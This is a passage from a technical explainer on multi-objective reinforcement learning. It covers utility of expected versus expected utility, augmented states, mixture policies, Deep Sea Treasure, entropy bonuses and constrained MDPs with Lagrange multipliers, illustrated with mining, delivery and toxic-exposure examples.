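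Discounting complicates the bookkeeping, since a kilo mined later counts for less. The designer can add the time to the state as well. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, avoid the clock by tracking what they call the stock. After each step they add the new reward to the stock and divide the result by γ, which keeps old and new rewards in proportion. In exchange, the utility function has to satisfy a condition for some number α between 0 and 1:

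u(γx) = αu(x) + (1 − α)u(0)

A utility equal to the smaller of two amounts satisfies the condition with α = γ, because shrinking both amounts by a tenth shrinks the smaller one by a tenth. A bonus for mining more than ten kilos doesn't satisfy it, because shrinking eleven kilos by a tenth loses the whole bonus, while shrinking twenty kilos by a tenth loses none of it. For endless runs, Pires and colleagues also require that utility change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the stock.

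Researchers studying financial and other risks arrived at this idea before most researchers studying multiple objectives. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces it to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 for conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst few percent of runs. Because that measure isn't an average utility, the designer fixes a threshold, uses the average penalty for falling short of it as the utility, and then searches for the right threshold. A practical drawback, described in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), is that this formulation gives the agent very few rewards to learn from.

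### What the larger state costs

Suppose a run lasts 30 days and each mineral yields a whole number of kilos from 0 to 10 per day. Each running total can then take 301 values. Tracking two minerals multiplies the number of states by up to 301², or 90,601, and tracking three multiplies it by up to about 27 million. If the yields aren't whole numbers, the totals are continuous and a table can't list them all.

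Sometimes a smaller record is enough. For the equal-parts customer, the change in utility depends only on the difference between the two totals, so the agent can store just that difference, which has 601 possible values. In other problems the totals add no information because they are the same every time the agent reaches a given state, for example when all rewards arrive on the last step. A neural network can also take the totals as extra inputs, as Pires and colleagues do, which avoids listing every combination.

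Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out another drawback. An agent that relies on running totals of its rewards has to keep measuring them for as long as it operates, whereas an agent trained on an ordinary scalar reward no longer needs the reward once it has learned its policy. Measuring rewards is easy in a video game, but engineers often train robots with thermal cameras, motion capture and other instruments that they would rather not use outside the laboratory.

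Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing the missing measurements with a model that predicts each reward, and show how this can lower utility. In their example, the first action yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent can then add whichever mineral is missing. If it can measure the first reward, it always ends with (4, 4) and a utility of 4. A model trained on the same data predicts the average, (2, 2), which never occurs. The agent then has to guess which mineral to add, and its average utility falls to 2.

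A different first action would have guaranteed (3, 3). Without measurements, that is the best the agent can do, but an agent trained with the true rewards would never learn this. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the model's predictions from the start if the measurements won't be available later.

### Why the utility of the average has no such repair

Even a complete record of the past would not give the same result for SER. Under SER, digging at site A alone or site B alone is worth 0, but a coin flip between them is worth 5. No scalar reward can produce these values, because the expected scalar return of a coin flip between two policies is always halfway between their own expected returns, which here would be 0.

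Requiring a scalar reward to identify only the best policy doesn't help much either. For the coin flip to have the highest scalar return, sites A and B must each have the same return as the flip. An agent could then always choose site A, and the customer would get nothing useful. Pires and colleagues prove more generally, for their augmented states, that a designer can convert an objective into a scalar reward only if it is the average of some utility over runs. A few non-linear functions meet this condition because they rank policies exactly as a weighted sum does. For example, the policy with the highest average revenue for the company also has the highest cube of that average.

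Kim and colleagues explain that under SER, the value of an action depends on what the whole policy yields on average. For the equal-parts customer, another kilo of the second mineral is valuable if the policy produces too little of it on average, and worthless otherwise. The agent can't tell which applies from its current state or from what has happened so far in the run. Kim and colleagues therefore jointly optimize how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

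### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Ordinary algorithms estimate the average return of each action, but ESR requires more than averages. Distributional methods estimate how likely each possible return vector is. The agent can then add its running total to each possible future return, apply the utility function to each sum and average the results. It can also use the same estimates to evaluate a policy under several utility functions without further training.

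Researchers are still working out how to learn such distributions when the reward is a vector. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) covers vector rewards and lets the discounting mix the objectives. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the distribution by a set of sample points, or particles. One of its test problems offers a safe action that averages (2, 1) and a risky one that averages (2.1, 0.9). These averages alone give an agent little basis for choosing between them, but the actions also differ in their chances of extreme outcomes.

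Pires and colleagues combine a distributional method with the stock. They trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and reach different scores on request. The user sets the initial stock to the negative of the desired score, and the agent tries to bring the stock to zero. For a fixed starting stock, an ordinary scalar reward could serve the same purpose, because the objective is an average utility.

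In problems with a fixed end, distributional methods can also handle some objectives that aren't average utilities. For example, Pires and colleagues describe a user who finds any chance of a negative return, large or small, equally unacceptable. Their method can optimize this objective, even though no reward on the augmented state reproduces it.

Even this method, which improves a policy one situation at a time, cannot optimise SER. Suppose the company starts in the north or the south with equal probability and can dig ten kilos of either mineral wherever it starts. Within each place, digging only one mineral has an SER of 0, whichever mineral it is, so comparing the options place by place gives no reason to prefer either. But digging the first mineral in both places averages (10, 0), which is worth 0, while digging the first in one place and the second in the other averages (5, 5), which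 is worth 5.

### Effects on several timescales at once

Some problems don't fit any one criterion. Mertens and colleagues use toxic exposure as their example, because a substance can do harm through a single high dose, through the total over a month, or through a moderate average over years. They simulated a small company that assigns three employees to three tasks each day for 30 days. The dose depends on the toxicity of the task and the skill of the employee, with some random noise. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

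| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each employee's utility falls along an S-shaped curve from near 1 at low doses to near 0 at high ones. The daily curve equals one half at a dose of 25, and the monthly curve equals one half at a dose of 400. Company utility is the sum of the three employees' utilities. RSR applies the daily curve to each day's doses, ESR applies the monthly curve to each month's totals, and SER applies the monthly curve to the average monthly totals. A fourth objective divides the RSR result by 30 and multiplies it by the other two.

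For ESR, Mertens and colleagues used a learning algorithm that takes past rewards into account. For SER, they used one that applies the utility function to the estimated averages. A standard algorithm was enough for RSR. For the combined objective, they used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the resulting doses over 50 simulated months.

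Under ESR, the employees switched tasks so that everyone's monthly dose stayed near 400, although some daily doses went over the limit. Under RSR, they mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills. Under SER, employees 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, but employee 3 often got the most toxic task. Under the combined objective, employee 3 got that task even more often. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, a need it might miss if it looked only at ESR or RSR.

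The difference between the ESR and SER schedules is weaker evidence than it seems. If all three employees end the month at exactly 400, the monthly utility is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If employee 3 does task 1 all month while employee 1 does task 2 and employee 2 does task 3, the doses are 187.5, 120 and 1,680 without noise, and the utility is about 1.98. The noise is too small to close that gap. So ESR also favours sacrificing employee 3, and the balanced schedule isn't the best one under its own criterion. The algorithms probably account for much of the difference. (An employer who wants everyone to be safe could use the smallest of the three utilities instead of their sum.)

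The contrast with RSR is better supported. Matching tasks to skills keeps every expected daily dose below 25, but employee 1 then receives about 525 over the month, well above 400. A reward based only on daily utility would never penalize that total.

Mertens and colleagues say that research has so far not optimized for several timescales at once, but Kim and colleagues had partly done so two months earlier. Their method can combine ESR with SER by applying one or more utility functions to each run, averaging the results, and then applying a further function to the averages. Per-step utility could be added as another objective, since it already adds up over time. But the final function must be concave, meaning that each further gain counts for no more than the last. The S-shaped curves in the toxicity problem are not concave at high doses, where a reduction helps more the closer the employee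 already is to the limit.

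## Non-linear utility of average outcomes

Under SER, a scalar reward can reproduce the utility of every policy only if the utility function ranks policies as a weighted sum would. But a designer who needs only one good policy can look for weights that give the user's best policy the highest scalar return. Whether this works depends on how that policy compares with the alternatives and on which policies the user will accept.

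Many non-linear utilities represent a preference for balance. Roijers and colleagues describe a fairness condition under which utility rises whenever the gap between two objectives narrows and their total stays the same. For example, if the objectives are the incomes of two villages, (6, 4) is better than (8, 2) under this condition. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) use concave welfare functions to pursue fairness in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A utility function over several objectives is concave if the utility of the average of any two outcomes is at least the average of their utilities. The customer who needs equal parts also has a concave utility, which is the smaller of the two amounts.

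### Policies that no weights make best

A graph with the first mineral on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis shows why no prices make the joint site, which yields (4, 4), the best choice. At given prices, all yields worth the same amount lie on a straight line. Raising that amount moves the line outwards, and the best site is the last one the line touches. The segment from A at (10, 0) to B at (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so the joint site lies below it and the line always touches A or B last.

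If the joint site yielded (6, 6), it would lie outside the segment and be the best site whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. An equal-parts customer would also choose it, so equal weights would give the right answer.

With a yield of (4, 4), the designer could still use a fixed scalar reward that gives the agent 1 for choosing the joint site and 0 for anything else. A similar reward exists for any deterministic stationary policy, giving 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes. But the designer has to know the best policy already to write this reward, so it doesn't help find that policy.

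### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarization is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and presented three test problems with known fronts. The standard illustration is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell per step. It should bring back as much treasure as possible in as little time as possible, but richer treasures lie farther away.

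| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies, because a richer treasure always takes longer to reach. Suppose we subtract c units of treasure for each step. The nearest treasure is then worth 1 − c and the farthest 124 − 19c. The farthest is worth more when c is below about 6.83, and the nearest when c is above that. Where the two are equal, both are worth −5.83, while the treasure of 74 is worth −42.17 and the treasure of 50 is worth −45.67. None of the eight treasures in between is best at any value of c.

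Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this problem with weights ranging from 0 to 1. With weighted sums, the agents found only the nearest and farthest treasures. With the Tchebycheff function, which scores a policy by its distance from an ideal point, they found eight of the ten. Hypervolume is a common measure for comparing such results. Here it is the area of the graph that the found policies dominate, measured from a reference point of 25 steps and no treasure. It was 762 for the weighted sums and averaged 938 for the Tchebycheff function, compared with 1,155 for the full Pareto front.

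With suitable weights, the Tchebycheff agents could have found all ten treasures, but they almost never found the treasure of 24. Van Moffaert and colleagues suggest that the weights they tried were too far apart, since the much richer treasure of 50 is only one step farther. In one case, training with the weights fixed at 0.4 for time and 0.6 for treasure found six different treasures. This is useful for mapping the options, but a user with one known utility function wants the single best policy. The results probably varied partly because the ideal point moved whenever the agent found a better result, so the agent was never maximizing one fixed utility.

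Their method also applies the utility function separately in each state to estimates of what each action will yield. Nothing in Deep Sea Treasure is random, which makes those estimates easier to learn. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) study how the state-by-state choice of actions and noise in the estimates cause problems when rewards or moves are random. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead combine the Tchebycheff function with an actor-critic method, in which the agent learns a policy and an estimate of its value side by side. They aim for Pareto-stationary policies, which no small change can improve on every objective at once.

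An experiment with weighted sums can miss part of a front because training failed, rather than because of the front's shape. Van Moffaert and colleagues also tested a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a problem with three objectives and 470 policies on the front. With 64 weight settings, weighted sums found 25 undominated policies and the Tchebycheff function found 38. But under most settings of the weighted sum, training failed and the car never got out of the valley within the time limit.

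Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured such training problems in simulated control tasks. In 36% to 53% of training steps, the objectives pulled the policy in opposing directions, and weighting them early cancelled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Ambadkar and colleagues kept the weighted sum but applied the weights later in each update, and found broader fronts than earlier methods. (They also trained the agent to behave differently for different weights, which probably accounts for some of the gain.)

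### Which policies the user allows

Suppose the submarine tosses a coin to choose between the nearest and the farthest treasure. On average it needs 10 steps and brings back 62.5 units, which beats the treasure of 50 on both objectives. Suitably biased coins beat all eight treasures in between. A user who cares only about averages and accepts coin tosses therefore loses nothing when weighted sums miss those eight treasures. Such a policy is called a mixture policy because it picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The coin flip between sites A and B beats the joint site in the same way.

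An agent can sometimes get the same benefit by rotating between actions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, with a single state and three actions that pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating one action forever is worth (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), and none of these dominates another. An agent that alternates between the first two actions, starting with the first, gets

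(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²))

At γ = 0.9 this is about (15.8, 14.2), which dominates (10, 10). In general, repeating the third action yields 1/(1 − γ) on each objective, which equals (1 + γ)/(1 − γ²). Alternating therefore yields more on the second objective when 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5.

Other schedules can dominate the third action at lower discount factors. With γ = 0.4, an agent that takes the first action once and the second forever after gets (3, 2), compared with (1.67, 1.67) for always taking the third action. Some schedule dominates the third action unless γ is below one third.

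If utility is the smaller of the two totals, the agent can improve on simple alternation. At γ = 0.9, it can always take the action that adds to whichever discounted total is smaller so far. The gap between the totals then shrinks towards zero, and each total approaches 15. No policy can do better, because the two totals can't add up to more than 30. Tossing a fair coin at every step also averages (15, 15), but this policy gets that result in every run, so it is also the best one under ESR. However, the agent has to keep track of the totals or the time. The mining company can't switch between sites if it has to commit its equipment to one.

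Roijers and colleagues use these facts to work out what the designer needs to compute. Their classification assumes that utility never falls when an objective improves, and it applies to utilities of average outcomes.

| User's utility | Deterministic policies only | Randomized policies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, known | One stationary policy | The same |
| Non-linear, known | One policy, possibly non-stationary | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
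| Linear, weights unknown | A best stationary policy for every set of weights | The same |
| Non-linear, unknown | A policy for every value vector on the Pareto front, possibly non-stationary | A best deterministic stationary policy for every set of weights, which the user can then mix |

The designer needs the full Pareto front in only one of the eight cases. Randomization makes the front unnecessary because mixtures of deterministic stationary policies are enough. If a policy achieved average outcomes that no mixture could match, it would be better than every mixture for some set of weights. But for any weights, some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as every other policy, and the mixtures include that policy.

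The user still has to mix the right policies. If the joint site yielded (6, 6), an equal mixture of A and B would average only (5, 5). A user who wants more of the first mineral should instead mix A and the joint site equally, for an average of (8, 3).

Caring about average outcomes doesn't settle whether randomizing is acceptable. A hospital that treats thousands of patients may well care about its average cure rate and average level of side effects, and a mixture of two treatments may give the best averages. But each patient's treatment would be chosen at random, and patients would probably object. They would have nearly the same complaint if the hospital used a deterministic rule, such as giving one treatment to odd-numbered patients and the other to even-numbered ones.

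### Ties

If policies can be randomized, every point on the Pareto front maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this holds even for stationary policies, which can randomize at each step but can't base an action on an earlier coin toss. The value vectors of these policies form a convex set, so every point on the line between two attainable vectors is also attainable. Lu and colleagues write that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade and had blamed weighted sums for missing policies. They note that the result also follows from older work on constrained problems. The result is consistent with the Deep Sea Treasure experiments because the agents in those experiments learned deterministic policies.

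A stationary policy that matches a mixture's average outcomes can need action probabilities that differ from the mixture's weights. Suppose an agent comes to a junction. Turning left ends the run, and turning right leads back to the junction two times out of three and otherwise ends the run. An agent that always turns left makes one left turn per run, and one that always turns right makes three right turns on average. An equal mixture of the two averages 0.5 left turns and 1.5 right turns. To match this, a stationary policy has to turn right with probability 3/4. Turning right with probability 1/2 would average 0.75 turns each way.

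A fixed scalar reward may not be enough, even though suitable weights exist for every point on the front. Weights that make a mixture best give each of its parts the same score, as with the coin flip between sites A and B. Ordinary algorithms tend to return a deterministic policy, so the customer who wants equal parts would receive only one of the minerals. Changing the weights doesn't help, because at any w other than 0.5 one of the two sites is the only best choice.

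Lu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. From the first state, three deterministic policies are on the front, with value vectors of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The first policy is best when the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, the second when it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the third when it is above 1/2. Every other point on the front is optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2. A user whose utility is the smaller of the two values would want (7.25, 7.25), which lies between the second and third vectors. Equal weights give this point the same score as (12.5, 2), which is worth only 2 to that user.

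The tie disappears when the best point is a corner of the attainable set, like a joint site with a yield of (6, 6), or when the front is curved, which can happen if the agent has a continuous range of actions. Some non-linear utilities always have a best point at a corner. For example, if a buyer will use only one of the two minerals, whichever is more plentiful, utility is the larger of the two averages. Mixing A and B would lower it, and maximizing a reward that counts only one mineral gives a best policy.

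Finding the weights is easier than breaking the tie. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the case where utility is the smallest of the scores. The weights to find are those that minimize the highest weighted score any policy can reach. In the mining example, that score is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). Its minimum, at w = 0.5, is 5, which is also the utility of the best mixture. The paper shows that the highest weighted score is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the minimum. But the minimum usually lies where two linear pieces meet, and two policies tie there.

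### A bonus for randomizing

Lu and colleagues break ties by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which makes the front curved. The term is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a number α. For each choice of weights, exactly one point on the new front is then best, and a small change in the weights moves that point only slightly.

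Choosing α involves a trade-off. The next table shows the equal-parts customer's utility from applying the method to the three mining sites, with the weights exactly right and slightly off.

| α | Utility at w = 0.50 | Utility at w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anywhere from 0 to 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 4.84 | 4.42 |
| 5 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

A small bonus barely changes the problem but leaves the result sensitive to the weights. Increasing the bonus reduces that sensitivity but wastes some of the output, because rewarding unpredictability also makes the agent pick the joint site more often.

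In tests on four simulated robots, the resulting algorithm earned higher weighted returns than two earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied much less between training runs. On a one-legged hopping robot, Lu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.02 to 0.8. Larger values made learning faster and more stable, but at 0.8 the final performance fell. The tests show that the bonus stabilizes training, but because all the scores were weighted sums, they don't show how well a designer can use it to reach the optimum of a non-linear utility.

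The bonus is also a fixed scalar reward only in a loose sense. Its formula never changes, but its value depends on how likely the agent was to take the action, so the same action in the same state can receive a different bonus as the policy changes.

### Changing the reward during training

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) use no such bonuses but change the reward after every round of training. They prove that some concave goals have no fixed reward with exactly the same set of best policies. A goal such as visiting all states equally often may require randomness, but every fixed reward has a deterministic policy among its best ones. The "reward" in the title therefore refers to a sequence of rewards.

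In the simplest version, the designer averages the outcomes of all the policies trained so far and calculates how much utility would rise with a little more of each objective. These amounts, the gradient of the utility function, become the weights for the next round. An ordinary algorithm then finds the best policy for those weights. The final answer is a mixture of all the policies.

For the equal-parts customer, only the scarcer mineral has any weight. Suppose the agent picks site A in the first round, for an average of (10, 0). The second mineral is scarcer, so the next round rewards only that mineral and the agent picks site B, which brings the average to (5, 5). The minerals are now tied. If the agent picks A again, the average becomes (6.67, 3.33), and it picks B in the following round. Although no single round produces a balanced policy, the mixture approaches the best one, with a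 utility of 4.44 after nine rounds and 4.95 after 99.

Zahavy and colleagues analyse this as a game between the agent and an opponent who sets the reward. For the equal-parts customer, the connection is easy to see:

min(x, y) = the lowest value of wx + (1 − w)y for any w between 0 and 1

The opponent looks for the weights under which the agent's output is worth least, and the agent does best by leaving no mineral scarce. For other concave utilities, the opponent's score has an extra term that depends only on the weights. If both players use suitable learning rules, the gap between the mixture's utility and the best possible utility shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds. Halving the gap takes about four times as many rounds.

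The amount of experience needed depends on how thoroughly the agent trains in each round. If it nearly solves each round's problem before the reward changes, halving the error takes about eight times as much experience. If it makes only one update per round, the factor is four, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Both figures apply when the designer knows exactly how often each policy visits each state. Estimating these frequencies from fresh data each round can raise the factor of four to eight, and Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing old data would avoid this increase.

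If the utility isn't concave, the same procedure still gives upper and lower bounds on the best possible utility, but it may not find the best policy. The user also has to accept either a random choice between policies or a stationary policy that randomizes at each step.

### Optimizing how often the agent takes each action

Another option is to skip the weights and work with the utility function directly. Let d(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, counting later steps for less if there is a discount. The policy's value vector is then

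value = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

where the sum covers all states and actions. For the mining company, let x, y and z be the shares of runs at site A, site B and the joint site. The problem is to maximize the smaller of 10x + 4z and 10y + 4z, with shares that add up to one. The solution is half A and half B, and there is no tie because the utility function itself scores A alone at 0. In problems with several states, the frequencies also have to balance, so that the agent enters each state as often as it acts there. When utility is concave, this problem has no false peaks. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the probabilities for a stationary policy.

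Improving both objectives can require changing the action frequencies in several states at once. In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, suppose the agent starts by choosing each action with equal probability in both states, which gives it (8.25, 5.25). Changing its behaviour in only one state always raises one objective and lowers the other. But if it always takes the first action in the second state and takes the first action 60% of the time in the first state, it gets (8.9, 5.6), which is better on both. An agent that changes its behaviour one state at a time, and accepts only changes that improve both objectives, would therefore keep its initial policy.

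Kim and colleagues' method learns from recorded runs and optimizes these frequencies with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded behaviour. They illustrate the need for this with a two-step problem in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two objectives, so outcomes are ranked by the product of the objectives. An equal mixture of the two extreme actions has a product of 25, a middle action has 16, and each extreme action alone has 9. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum picks only the extremes. In their experiments, policies trained for SER, ESR and combinations of the two behaved in distinctly different ways.

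*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) also combines objectives with a concave function, but it adjusts the policy directly, in small steps that raise the overall utility. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend this approach to problems with too many states to list, if known features describe how the states follow one another. Their algorithm estimates the current frequencies, uses them to compute a temporary reward for each action, improves the policy a little and repeats. It also adds a bonus to encourage the agent to explore actions whose consequences are still uncertain. It again outputs a mixture of all the policies it has produced.

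Halving the error takes about 16 times as many runs if the algorithm collects new runs for every update, and about four times as many if it reuses old ones, not counting an error in the second case that depends on the type of policy. Both rates match the rates for ordinary reinforcement learning in comparable settings, so a concave goal need not make learning much slower as the required accuracy increases.

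The guarantee covers goals such as imitating an expert or exploring widely, but it doesn't yet extend to the equal-parts customer, because Lin and colleagues assume the utility is smooth and a sum of separate terms, one per step. The customer's utility has a kink where the two amounts are equal, and it depends on totals over the whole run, so a shortage on one day can be made up on another.

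## Constraints, strict priorities and the axioms behind a scalar reward

People often state what they want as a goal with a limit, such as delivering as many parcels as possible while keeping the average harm from accidents below some level. This is another non-linear utility of average outcomes. It equals the average number of parcels delivered if average harm is within the limit, and minus infinity otherwise. This kind of problem is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes the expected sum of one reward while keeping the expected sums of the others within fixed limits.

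### A limit on average harm

Suppose a delivery company has a fast policy with a value of 10 and a harm of 4, and a slow policy with a value of 4 and a harm of 0. Average harm may not exceed 2. If the company picks the fast policy with probability p, the average value is 4 + 6p and the average harm is 4p. So p can be at most 1/2, and the best policy is to pick each with equal probability, which gives an average value of 7 and an average harm of 2.

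A designer who wants a fixed scalar reward could subtract a penalty for each unit of harm. The policies then score as follows:

| Penalty per unit of harm | Fast | Slow | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

If the penalty is below 1.5, the fast policy scores highest and breaks the limit. If it is above 1.5, the slow policy scores highest, and the company loses 3 units of value that it could have gained within the limit. At exactly 1.5, all mixtures of the two policies tie, so the agent may end up with either pure policy.

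As with the mining sites, the problem disappears if a single policy beats the mixture. For example, a third policy with a value of 7.5 and a harm of 2 would be optimal for any penalty between 1.25 and 1.75.

### The right penalty and the wrong policy

The critical penalty of 1.5 is a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. To find it, the designer scores each policy by

value − λ(harm − 2)

and imagines an opponent who picks λ, which can't be negative, to make the score as low as possible. Against a policy that breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ and push the score down forever. Against a policy that keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the score equal to the value. Maximizing the score against this opponent is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

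If the opponent must choose λ first, the company can get the larger of 10 − 2λ (fast) and 4 + 2λ (slow). The opponent minimizes this by choosing λ = 1.5, where both are 7. So the multiplier gives the correct value of the best policy. Allowing one more unit of harm would raise that value by the multiplier, 1.5, to 8.5. But the multiplier doesn't determine which of the tied policies the agent should use.

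Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers reduce a constrained problem to an ordinary one. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins and loses equally often whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good as any other strategy until Bob switches to paper. Only the even mixture is safe once Bob can respond, just as only the equal mixture of fast and slow is safe once λ can change.

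Constraints can also make the best policy depend on how often the agent starts in each state. This never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process, because some policy is best from every starting point. Szepesvári gives an example in which only the first step counts and the second of two rewards must not be negative on average. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both rewards and has no choice to make. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, it has to stay there with probability 3/4. At 60%, that probability falls to 1/3, and at 50% or less the agent can always move.

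With n limits, at least one of the best stationary policies randomizes in at most n states, and linear programming can find it. Ruling out randomness makes the problem much harder. Even checking whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other famously difficult problems. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town, and the limits force its discounted total to be exactly what it would get by returning home every N steps, where N is the number of towns. A deterministic policy can meet those limits only by visiting every other town exactly once before returning home.

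### Adjusting the penalty during training

Many algorithms for constrained problems raise the penalty when the agent exceeds a limit and lower it when the agent is below the limit. Suppose the delivery company starts with λ = 0 and adds 0.2 × (harm − 2) after every delivery, and the agent always uses the best policy for the current λ. It makes four fast deliveries while λ rises from 0 to 1.6. The fifth delivery is slow, which lowers λ to 1.2, and from then on the agent alternates between fast and slow deliveries. After 100 deliveries it has made 52 fast ones, with an average value of 7.12 and an average harm of 2.08. The total excess harm never goes above 8 units, so the average approaches the limit as deliveries continue.

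As in Zahavy and colleagues' method, the agent succeeds only because the reward keeps changing. λ is always 0.2 times the total excess harm, so it works as a memory. If the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the company gets either the fast policy or the slow one.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Tossing a fair coin at every choice gives a third of the time in each place, which is optimal. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in each region. If both region rewards are below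 1, it returns to the base as often as it can and spends too little time in the regions. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, it stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

Their solution is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for each setting of the multipliers. After deployment, it keeps updating the multipliers and switches to the policy for their current values. If some policy satisfies every requirement with room to spare, and some technical conditions hold, the agent meets all the requirements in the long run with probability one. Its average reward also comes close to the best possible, and smaller updates bring it closer. In a larger version with four regions and requirements of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the agent met all four in each of 100 test runs.

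A more common method trains a single policy and the multipliers together. In the three-place task, an agent trained this way had to relearn its behaviour every time a multiplier crossed the critical value. In one case the multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The agent still met the requirements on average over all of training, though with larger temporary violations.

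The relative speed of the two adjustments matters too. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. When the penalty adjusted faster than the policy, the policy settled near a half. When the penalty adjusted more slowly, the policy kept swinging between the extremes, because it could shift entirely to one action before the penalty changed enough to reverse it. According to the post, nearly all papers that used two speeds had made the penalty the slower one. Even with the faster penalty, the policy converged slowly and with oscillations, and Szepesvári knew of no complete proof that this approach works.

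### A fixed reward for a long series of runs

A limit on the average over a long period is easier to convert. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add a running tally of excess harm to the state and give the agent

reward − [Φ(new tally) − Φ(old tally)]

at each step, where Φ is a penalty that is zero until the tally becomes positive and then rises. As in the conversion for average utility, the terms in the middle cancel. The total is therefore the ordinary reward minus the penalty for the final tally.

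Suppose the delivery company treats 100 deliveries as one run with a total allowance of 200 units of harm, and Φ is 2 for each unit above that. Using only the fast policy earns 1,000 − 400 = 600. Using only the slow one earns 400, and using each for half of the deliveries earns 700, which is the maximum. The designer can fix this reward in advance, and the agent doesn't need to randomize.

Yu and colleagues chose a Φ that rises gently at first and then in a straight line, because a penalty that kept getting steeper would produce enormous rewards once the tally was large. They prove that the total shortfall in reward and the total excess harm both grow roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so the agent needs about four times as many steps to halve the average error. Earlier methods with comparable assumptions either had weaker guarantees or needed impractical amounts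 of computation. Part of the difficulty was that changing the multipliers changes the reward, and with it the values the agent is trying to estimate.

The tally makes the state much larger, because the algorithm allows it about four million possible values for 10,000 steps. All the deliveries must also share the tally. If a thousand robots each made one delivery and couldn't communicate, they would have no shared tally, so each would have to toss a coin.

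### Strict priority

Some users don't want to trade harm against value at all. Under a strict priority, also called a lexicographic ordering, the user compares policies on the first objective and looks at the second only to break ties. Alphabetical order works the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

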